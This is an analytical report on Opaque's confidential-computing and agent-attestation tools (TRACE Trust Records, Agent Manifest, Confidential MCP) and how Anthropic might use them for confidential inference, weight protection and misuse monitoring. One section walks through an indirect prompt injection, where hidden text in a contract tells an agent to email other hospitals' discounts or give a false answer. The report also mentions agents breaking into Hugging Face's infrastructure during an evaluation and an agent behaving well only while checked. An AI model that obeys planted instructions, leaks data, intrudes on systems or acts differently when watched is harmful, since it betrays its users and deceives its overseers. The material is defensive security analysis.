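The second purpose was to protect against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most secure connections have used to agree on a secret key. An attacker could record encrypted contracts today and decrypt them years later, so customers whose data must stay secret for a long time have reason to switch early.

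The sample attestation document, dated 21 May, lists ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, all newer methods designed to resist such attacks. These protect only the parts of the system that use them, and the AMD and Intel chips sign their attestation reports with older elliptic-curve methods. Someone with a large quantum computer could therefore forge a report even if Opaque's own signatures were secure. Preventing such forgery is less urgent than protecting recorded traffic, because the forger would need the quantum computer at the time of the attack.

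There is little evidence that customers used the acquired technology. In its May press release, Opaque (2026) calls the technology "already proven in real-world use cases" but names none. The release's example of a national healthcare system is hypothetical.

In June, Converge Digest's *OPAQUE Launches Open Framework for Verifiable AI Agents and Secure MCP* (2026) reported that Opaque and TII were still adding the quantum-resistant methods to version 3.0 of the platform. Opaque planned to make that version generally available in July, and banks, software companies and government AI programmes were evaluating it. TII (2026) confirms that it contributed the quantum-resistant protection, but neither that protection nor the training technology has a documented customer deployment.

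### ServiceNow and the debt buyer

The best-documented deployment is an agent that answers ServiceNow salespeople's questions about their commissions. In BigDATAwire's *Keeping Data Private and Secure with Agentic AI* (2025), Opaque co-founder Chester Leung explains that the agent needs sensitive information, such as annual contract values, to show how ServiceNow calculated a payment. Help desk staff previously collected and anonymised this information by hand.

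*Confidential agentic AI on Azure helps ServiceNow respond to sales commission inquiries* (Hande, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes an agent that ran on Azure confidential virtual machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The average response time fell from four days to eight seconds, and salespeople reported that 74% of the agent's answers were accurate.

The fall in response time is weak evidence of what Opaque's technology contributed, because almost any AI agent can answer in seconds. Confidential computing may have helped ServiceNow get permission to use the data, but Hande doesn't compare the agent with one running on ordinary servers. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the salespeople rated. If the figure is typical, about a quarter of the answers were wrong or unsatisfactory, which matters for questions about pay.

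Constellation Research's *Vinay Pillai*, an awards entry for the ServiceNow executive behind the project, adds that the help desk had 70 people and served more than 6,000 salespeople. It reports a 56% reduction in operating costs. But it gives the agent's accuracy as 94% in one paragraph and 74% in another, and it describes the original four days as both the average response time and the maximum for complex questions, so the numbers are weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

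According to Opaque's May 2026 press release, ServiceNow also runs the platform "in production" to offer AI features to its own customers without exposing their data. The release gives no details, and the accounts from Microsoft and Constellation Research cover only the internal help desk.

AMD's white paper describes another deployment, at a large US company that buys consumer debt. AMD doesn't name the company, but it is probably Encore Capital, a debt buyer that Opaque listed as a customer. Hundreds of debt settlement companies send it files containing Social Security numbers. Staff used to process these files by hand, in readable form. With Opaque's platform, the files arrive encrypted, and approved programs process them inside AMD confidential virtual machines on Azure.

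This looks more like the data analysis Opaque began with than an AI agent making its own decisions. The debt buyer also wanted proof that the platform had deleted the data afterwards. AMD describes signed audit records but does not explain how they would prove that no other copy remained. It gives no figures for the time or money saved.

### The claim of "4–5x faster"

Opaque repeatedly claimed that its platform moved AI projects into production four to five times faster, but it does not appear to have published how it measured this. A meaningful figure would require comparing similar projects with and without the platform, and defining when each project began and when it reached production.

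Opaque made a weaker claim when it announced Gateway, saying that customers reported "up to a 5x faster time to first value". A useful trial could count as first value long before a product is ready for daily use. By October 2025, SiliconANGLE was reporting Opaque's claim of four to five times faster deployment, along with 67% lower deployment costs and accuracy of up to 99%, well above the 74% that Hande reported for ServiceNow.

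The claim of a four- to fivefold speedup then became part of the standard company description, as in the February 2026 funding announcement that Intel Capital published. AMD's white paper from the same month claims only that customers "may see faster time-to-production for selected workloads", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### How a document can mislead an attested agent

An attested agent can still follow instructions from the wrong person. Suppose a hospital sends the software company a contract with a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph is an instruction for any AI reading the document to find the discounts given to other hospitals and email them to an outside address. The sales manager can't see the paragraph, but the agent extracts it with the rest of the contract, and the model may treat it as an instruction to follow. This is called indirect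 prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in something the agent reads instead of typing it into the chat.

Attestation would not detect the attack, because the hardware is genuine and the agent, its model and its policies are the versions the company approved. The agent already has permission to read the contracts, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the TEE.

Policy checks can stop the email if the rules forbid it. Opaque built its agent controls on the Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks each action outside the language model, so persuasive text in a contract can't change the check's rules. A single policy decision takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which documents the toolkit.

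But the agent may have a legitimate reason to send emails, such as reminding customers to renew. If the rules allow it to read all the contracts and email any customer, the toolkit will approve both steps of the theft. In a similar example from Microsoft, an agent reads a customer list and posts it to a public Slack channel. The toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection or harmful combinations of permitted actions, although Microsoft is working on rules that cover whole sequences of actions.

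Confidential MCP moves the checks on tool calls into a TEE. This makes the checks harder to tamper with, but a permissive rule still allows the same calls. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes it as a developer preview.

The company could limit the damage with narrower rules that let the agent read only the contracts needed for the question, restrict emails to approved addresses and require a person to approve each message. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* also specifies scanning tool output for prompt injection, passwords and personal data. Scanning may catch an obvious instruction, but an attacker can reword it.

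Rules that limit an agent's actions do little to stop it from giving a false answer. The hidden paragraph could instead tell the agent to report that the hospital has no right to cancel. To obey, the model would only need to search the contracts and reply to the manager, which are both part of its job. The audit log would show a normal search but not the false answer.

Opaque claims in its FAQ that its combination of TEEs, guardrails and audit logs "prevents prompt injection". A TEE can ensure that the approved guardrails run, but not that they detect every attack. Poddar's slides contain a more modest promise, to control what agents do, "not what they say".

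A badly configured policy would also pass attestation, which "does not prove that the policy is the right policy", according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if developers forget to load any rules. Attestation would then confirm only that the agent was running with the configuration they had registered. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, which blocks every action the rules do not explicitly allow.

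## Records that show what an AI agent did

In June 2026, about four months before the sale, Opaque published TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open format for recording what an AI agent did. Opaque released two related tools with it. Agent Manifest lists what an agent consists of and who approved it, and Confidential MCP checks the agent's tool calls.

### Why a written policy isn't proof

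Suppose the software company with the sales agent promises a hospital that the agent can't email contract terms to outsiders. The company can show the hospital its policy file and the agent's log, but neither proves that the policy was in force. *cMCP*, the Confidential MCP page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, describes three ways this could go wrong. An administrator could swap the policy after someone approved it. Malicious code could change a decision from "deny" to "allow" in memory. Anyone who holds the log's signing key could write a new log afterwards and sign it.

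A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, treats an agent's record of its own actions as a self-report until someone links it to independently checked evidence about the machine.

OpenAI's agents recently broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), Opaque cited the incident to argue that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force or what the system did. Opaque added that a company running an open-weight model on its own servers has the same problem, because owning the weights doesn't prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

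Siddique (2026) points out in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that authorisation determines whether a program may make a call, while monitoring shows operators what their own systems reported. Neither of these ordinary security tools gives an outsider evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word. Imran Siddique was Opaque's chief platform officer and led the work on Agent Manifest and Confidential MCP.

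### A Trust Record, field by field

TRACE defines a small signed file called a Trust Record. The table shows an invented record for the sales manager's question about which hospitals can cancel their contracts. Its fields follow the sample in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, but the hashes are shortened here. The last column gives the existing standard that each field is based on.

| Field | Invented value | What it records | Standard |
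|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | TRACE v0.1 | The version of the format | EAT |
| Issued at | 3 September 2026, 14:05 | When the software made the record | EAT |
| Subject | contracts-agent, production | Which agent the record covers | SPIFFE |
| Model | An open-weight model, weights hash 71c4… | Which model the agent used | AIBOM |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, measurement 9e02… | The type of TEE and the software in it | RATS |
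| Policy | Version 12, hash b85d…, "enforce" | Which rules applied, and whether they could block a call | None |
| Data class | Confidential | How sensitive the data was | None |
| Tool transcript | 3 calls, hash 40fa… | The agent's tool calls | MCP |
| Build provenance | Level 2, hash c316… | How someone built the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | The result of an attestation check | EAR |
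| Transparency | An address in a public registry | Where to find the record's public entry | SCITT |
| Confirmation key | A public key | The key for checking the record's signature | EAT |

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* sets out a general design for attestation. EAT is a file format for attestation evidence, and EAR is a format for a verifier's conclusions about that evidence. The IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026) covers EAR in more detail. SPIFFE gives each program a name that other systems can check, and SLSA grades how well a software producer can show where a program came from. SCITT is a design for public logs that nobody can edit unnoticed. An AIBOM is a list of an AI model's components.

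Software inside the TEE signs the record with a private key that never leaves the TEE. The chip signs a separate attestation report on the software, and the record's signing key has to be tied to that report. An auditor can then use AMD's root certificate to check the report, and the matching public key to check the record.

The tool transcript works like the launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine. Suppose the agent searches the contracts, looks up the revenue and then tries to send an email, which the policy blocks. The software hashes each call together with the previous result:

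hash 1 = hash(starting value, search)

hash 2 = hash(hash 1, revenue lookup)

hash 3 = hash(hash 2, blocked email)

The record only has to include the last hash, because that hash depends on all three calls and their order. According to AgenTrust's documentation, version 0.2 of the format adds a short entry for each call, with the tool's name, the class of data and the policy's decision. From these entries, the hospital could see that the agent tried to send an email and that the policy stopped it, without seeing another hospital's contract.

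### What the check would catch

The hospital's auditor can check the record offline, without contacting the company that issued it. But the auditor needs to get the approved policy hash and software measurement from a source other than the record, because the signature alone would show only that nobody had changed the record since the software signed it.

| What the company does | What the auditor finds |
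|---|---|
| Changes "3 calls" to "2 calls" in the finished record | The signature doesn't match |
| Deletes the blocked email from the log | The log's last hash doesn't match the record |
| Loads a looser policy before the run | The policy hash differs from the approved one |
| Runs altered software that writes false records | The measurement differs from the approved one |
| Writes a false record and signs it with a new key | No attestation report covers the key |
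| Presents a record from an earlier run | The record is too old, if the auditor has set an age limit |
| Turns off blocking but keeps the approved policy | The signature and policy hash match, but the policy field shows the wrong mode |
| Runs the agent without making a record | Nothing, because there is no record to check |

TRACE's sample would fail a check on its age. Its issue time, given in seconds, corresponds to June 2025, but its registry address is dated June 2026. This is probably just a mistake in the example.

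The public registry should make it harder for a company to replace an awkward record with a better one later. In July, Siddique said the work of adding Confidential MCP's records to a public log was still in progress. Even a finished registry wouldn't reveal a run the company never recorded.

### Agent Manifest

A Trust Record gives the agent's name, but a company could change the agent's instructions and keep the name. Agent Manifest is a signed file that ties the name to a particular version of the agent. PyPI's *Agent Manifest SDK* lists ten things it can cover:

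- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions
- the policy
- the tools the agent may use
- the model
- the documents it can search
- its approved memory
- the log of its decisions
- the chain of delegation from a person to the agent
- the origin of its software
- records of human approval

The manifest mostly contains hashes of these things. If someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to reveal discounts, the prompt's hash changes and verification returns "mismatch". A manifest expires on a set date, 90 days after issue in the sample, and its owner can revoke it earlier.

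When an agent calls a commercial model over the internet, the model is the weakest entry in the manifest. The manifest gives only the model's version, because the customer doesn't have the weights to hash. A company that runs the model itself can include a hash of it.

TRACE's sample record doesn't address this problem. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and includes a hash of the weights, which an ordinary Anthropic customer couldn't calculate. Anthropic would have to supply the hash, and the customer would have to trust that it was correct unless Claude ran in a TEE that measured the weights.

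### Confidential MCP, and how the three fit together

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that the Model Context Protocol, which lets an agent use tools, has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Siddique created at Microsoft before joining Opaque, adds this check in ordinary software. Confidential MCP is a gateway that can run the check inside a TEE. It allows a call, blocks it or removes part of it.

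The hospital's contract would pass through the three projects like this:

1. The software company approves the agent and signs an Agent Manifest for it.
2. The gateway starts inside a TEE. It hashes its own code, policy and settings, and the chip includes the result in a signed attestation report.
3. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which applies the policy and adds the call to the log.
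4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a Trust Record.
5. The hospital's auditor checks the record against the manifest, the approved hashes and the chip maker's certificates.

The gateway makes one record per session by default, though a company can choose one per call. Siddique argues that per-call records suit the July 2026 version of MCP, which no longer keeps sessions. Any server can now handle any request, so no single server may end up handling a whole conversation.

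The gateway's configuration affects how strong the evidence is. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs calls that break the rules but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it lets them through without logging them. The gateway can also run on an ordinary laptop for testing, but then the record has a signature but no hardware proof.

The June version switched to this software mode automatically if it found no suitable hardware. A later version won't start without such hardware unless the developer has chosen software mode. But its automatic setting checks for a TPM before SEV-SNP or TDX, except on Azure's confidential virtual machines. A TPM is a security chip that can record which software a computer started but doesn't encrypt the computer's memory, and AgenTrust rates its assurance as "medium". A machine that supports SEV-SNP or TDX could therefore use its TPM instead and produce weaker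 evidence than it is capable of.

Confidential MCP has had some testing on real hardware. Siddique says the team's checking software worked on a genuine AMD report from Azure and a genuine Intel report from Google Cloud.

### What a valid record can miss

Records can be valid even when the policy allows harmful actions. Suppose a hidden paragraph in a contract causes the agent to email other hospitals' discounts to a customer, and the policy allows it. The record would show a permitted search and a permitted email, but it leaves out the contents of the calls, so the auditor couldn't tell from it that the email contained discounts.

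The record also covers only what passes through the gateway. "3 calls" means the gateway handled three calls, but an agent with a direct connection to the database could make a hundred more. The company has to block every other route, and AgenTrust's sandbox for this is still experimental. This weakens Opaque's use of the Hugging Face incident, because agents breaking into another company's systems may not send their attacks through an approved gateway.

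The tool at the other end of the call is also outside the TEE. If the agent sends a database a request to delete a patient's file, the gateway can record that it passed on the request, but not that the database deleted the file. Siddique lists addressing this as a later phase of the project.

Opaque and its partners present TRACE as a way to record which model ran. In July, however, Confidential MCP's records covered only the tool calls, the decisions about them, and the policy. The gateway handles the model's requests but cannot inspect its weights. Proving which model ran would require the software that loads the weights to measure them inside a TEE.

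Recording why a model did something would be much harder than recording what it did. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE doesn't record a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it goes through before it acts. A record also can't prove that a decision was correct, safe or legal. An agent with harmful aims could make sensible tool calls while someone is checking, and its record would look the same as a well-behaved agent's.

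Some of these gaps come from a choice to protect privacy. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a different format that includes the messages an agent exchanges. Investigators could learn more from such a record, but it might also contain the hospital's contract terms.

All of this assumes that the hardware is secure. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge the evidence behind a record, and Siddique acknowledges that TEE.fail extracted such keys from fully patched systems.

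### Who governs the projects

On 25 August 2026, Opaque contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation says AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Opaque and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute developed the format together, and promises to govern it without favouring any vendor.

It is less clear who hosts the technical work. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as the host. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same but corrected its article after learning that the foundation and Opaque had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

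The four outside backers have financial reasons to support TRACE. AMD and Intel sell the chips it relies on, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them. The institute's parent body had invested in Opaque. Their support makes it more likely that TRACE will work on common hardware, but doesn't show that customers want it. The five developers that the foundation named did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models many agents use.

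TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads from PyPI in its first ten weeks, or about 1,900 a day. Downloads are weak evidence of use because automated systems often download a package again every time they build or test a program, so one company can account for thousands. A list of organisations that rely on TRACE in production would be more informative, and Confidential MCP's developers have asked users to add their names to one.

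The projects' future is uncertain after the sale. LeMagIT and 三村 report that Opaque's team is going to Anthropic, but it is unclear whether that includes Siddique, or how much time Anthropic will give the maintainers for the open-source work.

The licences would let others take over the projects, because they allow anyone to copy and change the work. Confidential MCP uses the MIT licence, Agent Manifest uses Apache 2.0 and the TRACE specification uses a Creative Commons licence. But Confidential MCP was still a developer preview, and TRACE was only a draft at its launch, so a new team would have to finish them as well as maintain them.

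### Can the standard stay independent of Anthropic?

When Opaque gave TRACE to the Linux Foundation, Siddique promised that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". Since buying Opaque, Anthropic appears to employ at least some of the people who wrote TRACE, and it sells the kind of AI service that TRACE could be used to check.

The most obvious fear is that Anthropic could hide a flaw in the software so that its own false records pass verification. Open code protects against this fairly well, because anyone can inspect it or write a separate verifier, and can check a record against AMD's or Intel's certificates without involving Anthropic. Reviewers might still miss a subtle flaw, but that was also true when the authors worked for Opaque.

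Open code helps less with deciding what a record must contain. For example, the maintainers might have to decide whether a record for a hosted model needs a hash of the weights or only a version name. Requiring the hash would push Anthropic to prove which weights it used for each customer, so maintainers on its payroll would have a conflict of interest even if they acted in good faith.

Siddique warned before the sale that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer. Agent Manifest may already have been an example, as it gives AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX an attestation level of 2 and reserves level 3 for Opaque's runtime. Confidential MCP's June page also rated that runtime's assurance as "high", although the code to support it was a placeholder. A later version dropped the runtime from its list of hardware.

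Neutral governance could limit this drift only if people from other companies take part in the decisions. The August announcement covers only TRACE. In its launch announcement, OPAQUE (2026) described the standard as "open by design" and planned to submit Agent Manifest to the Agentic AI Foundation, another body under the Linux Foundation. It is unclear whether that happened before the sale. A neutral body could therefore govern the specification while Anthropic's employees maintain the software most people use to produce and check the records.

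Siddique also proposed that producing the evidence should be free, but that companies might pay a commercial authority to vouch for it, as websites do with certificate authorities. He acknowledged that this would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid. Opaque would have been an obvious candidate for the role, but Anthropic would be a poor one because it would be vouching for records about its own models and its competitors'.

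## What Anthropic could use the technology for

Anthropic has said very little publicly about its plans for Opaque. LeMagIT reports that Anthropic intends to make agents' workflows more secure, and the headline of 三村's article gives the same purpose. On 14 October, the day after the news broke, Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed ten recent posts going back to 1 September, none of them about Opaque.

Judging by Opaque's products, making agents "more secure" could include checking their tool calls and producing signed records like TRACE's. The technology could also help Anthropic hide customers' prompts from its own staff, protect Claude's weights from theft, and detect misuse without keeping conversations. Anthropic has published work on all three problems, but none of it mentions Opaque, so these uses are inferences.

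### Hiding prompts from Anthropic

If a hospital asked Claude to summarise a patient's record, the record, like the bank's loan file, would be readable in the server's memory while Claude worked on it. Under zero data retention, an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. This shortens the time in which someone could read the record, but the hospital still has to trust the provider not to keep it.

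Confidential inference means running the model inside TEEs, so that the prompts, the weights or both stay hidden from the machine's operator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out a design for it. In this design, the hospital owns the data, Anthropic owns the model, and a cloud company owns the machines. The design aims to let each of them keep its secrets from the other two. It relies on TEEs because Anthropic and Pattern Labs considered homomorphic encryption too immature for AI models.

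Outside the TEE, the cloud company runs a program called a loader, which starts the TEE, checks that it contains the approved software, and carries messages in and out through a single channel. Inside the TEE, a second program decrypts the model and runs it. This program contains no secrets of its own, so all three parties can inspect it. A prompt would travel like this:

1. The hospital checks the TEE's attestation report and encrypts the patient's record so that only the TEE can decrypt it.
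2. The loader passes the encrypted record into the TEE but can't read it.
3. The TEE decrypts the record and sends it to the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does most of the model's calculations.
4. The accelerator returns the summary, and the TEE encrypts it for the hospital.

In step 3, the CPU can encrypt the record again if the accelerator has its own TEE, as Nvidia's H100 does. Otherwise, the record crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and the designers can only make sure that nothing except the CPU's TEE has access to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is "not airtight".

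Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. Opaque's best-documented AI deployment used Nvidia H100s, so its software would probably need a lot of new work before it could protect prompts on TPUs or Trainium. The 2025 design also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the connections between accelerators. Large models run across many chips, so a real service would have to protect those connections too.

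There is no public evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way on any chip. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential inference, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level design, with no implementation that others could deploy. Opaque's February funding notice, as published by Intel Capital, lists Anthropic among the companies that have "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI, but doesn't distinguish those that have adopted it from those that have only endorsed it.

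The 2025 paper cites working examples from other groups, including a prototype from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, that runs private chats on H100 hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) reports that the TEE added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The laboratory warns that nobody has audited the code. The result shows that the method works but not how fast Claude would run, because the tested model is far smaller than the largest public models.

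If Anthropic built such a service, its staff and the cloud company's staff could not read the hospital's prompts by ordinary means. Attestation would have to cover the program in the TEE, the accelerator's firmware and settings, and any software that logs or filters the answers. An observer could still see when the hospital sent a prompt and roughly how long it was. Anything Claude sent to an outside tool would leave the protected environment. Someone with physical access to the server could also attack the TEE.

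Customers would also need to ask where the provider first decrypts the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a variant in which the cloud company decrypts it and passes the readable text into the TEE. This variant protects Anthropic's weights but not the hospital's record, yet it could also be sold as "confidential inference".

### What outsiders can inspect at Apple and Google

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE and confirm that the finished program matches that code, for example by building the program themselves and comparing the results.

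Apple and Google already run services of this kind, and outsiders can inspect much more of Apple's. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the software image of every production release and lists it in a public log, and iPhones send data only to servers whose software is in the log. Researchers can run the images on a Mac to look for flaws. Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which is slower.

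Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. The company has published a technical description and paid a security firm to review the system. But according to *OpenPcc*, the system is closed source and Google provides no compiled program for outsiders to examine. Users therefore have to rely on Google's description and the reviewers' work.

| System | What outsiders can inspect | What they have to take on trust |
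|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Every production release, and some source code | Apple's chips and the security of its data centres |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A technical description and an outside review | The software, the chips and the data centres |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | The 2025 paper | Everything else, since there is no public implementation |

Apple's approach would give Anthropic's customers much better evidence. But it would also require Anthropic to publish each release, including its mistakes, for attackers to study. Anthropic could limit what it reveals about Claude by publishing only the general program that loads the model and treating the weights and architecture as encrypted data, as the 2025 design does.

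### Protecting Claude's weights

Anyone who copied Claude's weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic could not take the copy back. Confidential computing could keep the weights from intruders, from the cloud company's staff and, in its strictest form, from Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic would encrypt the finished weights and store the decryption key in a key management service. The service's policy would allow it to release the key only to a TEE whose attestation report shows approved software running on genuine hardware, much as the hospital released the key to its records.

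Protecting both sides requires two checks, which Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes as mutual attestation. Anthropic needs proof before it releases the weights, and so does the hospital before it sends a record.

The key service can become an easier target than the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Main weakness |
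|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to use, sometimes with built-in support for TEEs | The cloud company, or a thief with the right administrator account, could change the policy |
| A separate machine that Anthropic owns | A thief in the cloud account can't change the policy | Anthropic has to secure the machine and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside a TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

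With the cloud company's service, a thief who took over Anthropic's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the policy to allow their own request, and ask for the key, without having to break any hardware.

Anthropic would also have to remove old software from the approved list. If a version with a known flaw stayed on it, a thief could start that version, receive the key in the normal way and then exploit the flaw.

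Key release controls which program gets the weights, but it doesn't limit what people can learn by using the model. A competitor could ask Claude millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. That model would have different weights and probably be less capable, but it could still reproduce much of what makes Claude valuable. Attestation can't detect this, because the approved program is answering questions as intended.

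A flaw in the approved program could expose the exact weights. An attacker could write a prompt that triggers a bug and lets them run code inside the TEE. The launch measurement would stay the same, and the new code could read the weights and send them out disguised as answers. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters has 1 terabyte of weights, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes per second. If Anthropic limited outgoing traffic to 10 kilobytes per second, it would take about three years. Such limits could give Anthropic time to notice a theft, though a busy service has to send out a lot of legitimate text.

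Anthropic would also have readable copies of the weights outside the TEE if it trained the model on ordinary machines or made an unencrypted backup. To keep the weights from its own staff, it would have to train the model inside TEEs or destroy the readable copies afterwards.

The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for model weights. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand theft by well-resourced attackers, including governments, and RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that these levels also require TEEs that resist physical attacks and keep the key to the weights inside the TEE. Intel and AMD exclude many physical attacks from their guarantees, so Opaque's software couldn't bring Anthropic up to level 4 on current chips without a lot of other protection. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, describes confidential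 computing as only one part of a system for securing weights.

### Watching for misuse without keeping conversations

If Anthropic can't read its customers' prompts, it can't see whether someone is using Claude to plan a cyberattack. Checking each conversation separately and then deleting it catches some misuse, but an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking requests. One account might ask how a bank's login system works, another might ask for a program that tests passwords, and a third might ask how to hide network traffic.

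For this reason, Anthropic began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the rule also covered the more restricted Mythos 5. Many customers in regulated industries found it hard to use models on those terms.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a customer can keep its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. The systems send any flags to the customer's staff to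 investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

Anthropic describes this as combining zero data retention with monitoring, but the conversations still exist. According to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they choose where to store it. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants all three has to choose each one.

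Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases, starting later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic had just argued that analysing each interaction alone was not enough, so it was temporarily accepting a risk it considered real, most likely because it didn't want to lose those customers.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations and gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer either stores the text or lets OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim until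 OpenAI published the technical details, which it had promised for September.

### How a classifier in a TEE could help

Anthropic's announcement explains who holds the stored conversations and the keys, but not how Anthropic protects the text while its software is processing it. A classifier, the program that checks whether a conversation should be flagged, needs decrypted text, which an ordinary server's administrators could also read.

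Opaque's technology could fill this gap. The customer's key service would release the key only to a TEE running an approved version of the classifier. The classifier would read the past 30 days of conversations, compare them across accounts, and output a category, a severity and the reference numbers of the suspicious conversations. The customer could use those numbers to look up the conversations, while Anthropic would learn only the category and severity.

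This would keep out Anthropic's staff and the operator of the machine. Attestation would have to cover the classifier, its weights, its rules and the format of its output. The format matters because a flag with room for a written explanation could repeat part of the prompt. Even a flag that gives only a category reveals something. If a law firm's prompts are flagged for biological weapons three times in a week, Anthropic could guess what one of the firm's cases is about.

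Anthropic would have good reason to keep the classifier secret, since attackers could practise against a public one until they found wording it missed. But customers can't tell what secret software does with their data. Anthropic could partly resolve this conflict by keeping the classifier's weights encrypted and publishing the surrounding program, which controls what can leave the TEE. Customers could then verify that only a short code gets out, though not what triggers a flag.

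A TEE might also help detect attacks spread across several companies' accounts. If each company's conversations are encrypted with its own keys, a classifier that reads one company's data at a time could miss the pattern. A shared TEE could receive keys from several companies and compare their conversations without showing any company's conversations to the others. This resembles the work Opaque's founders did at Berkeley on training a model with several hospitals' records, and getting everyone to approve the same program would be just as hard.

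Customers could instead ask for a cryptographic proof of which classifier produced the flags. But *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, explains that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose customers have a million conversations with Claude, of which 10 are harmful. The classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

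false alarms = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are correct = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Because harmful conversations are so rare, a classifier that is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations is wrong about more than 99% of the conversations it flags. A TEE could keep the text private while the classifier reads it, but it wouldn't make the classifier more accurate. Someone would still have to decide what to do with the 1,009 flagged conversations, and reading them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

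A second automated check could reduce the number of flags. If it cleared 98% of the false alarms and kept 8 of the 9 real cases, 28 flags would remain and about 29% of them would be correct. Two of the ten harmful conversations would go undetected instead of one. The improvement could be smaller in practice because both checks may make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a security engineer who is testing an employer's own network, because the engineer may ask exactly what a criminal would ask.

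The engineer's employer can settle that case with a phone call, while an Anthropic reviewer might learn little from reading the conversation. This is a strong reason to send flags to the customer. But a bank responsible for 10,000 of the million conversations would probably have about ten false alarms and no harmful conversations. Its security staff might get used to dismissing flags before a real one arrived.

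### Who should read flagged conversations?

The privacy argument is stronger when nearly every flag is false. If Anthropic's staff read all 1,009 conversations, about 1,000 would come from people or agents that had done nothing wrong, and some might include medical records or legal advice. Anthropic acknowledges that many customers work under rules about who may see such material and already have their own trained reviewers. A provider that can read conversations can also leak them or hand them over to a court. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, lists protection from subpoenas as a benefit of systems that the provider can't look into.

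The case for review by the provider is strongest when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. Sending flags to the customer works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the company wants to stop the thief, but badly if the company's managers are planning an attack, because the warning goes to them. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

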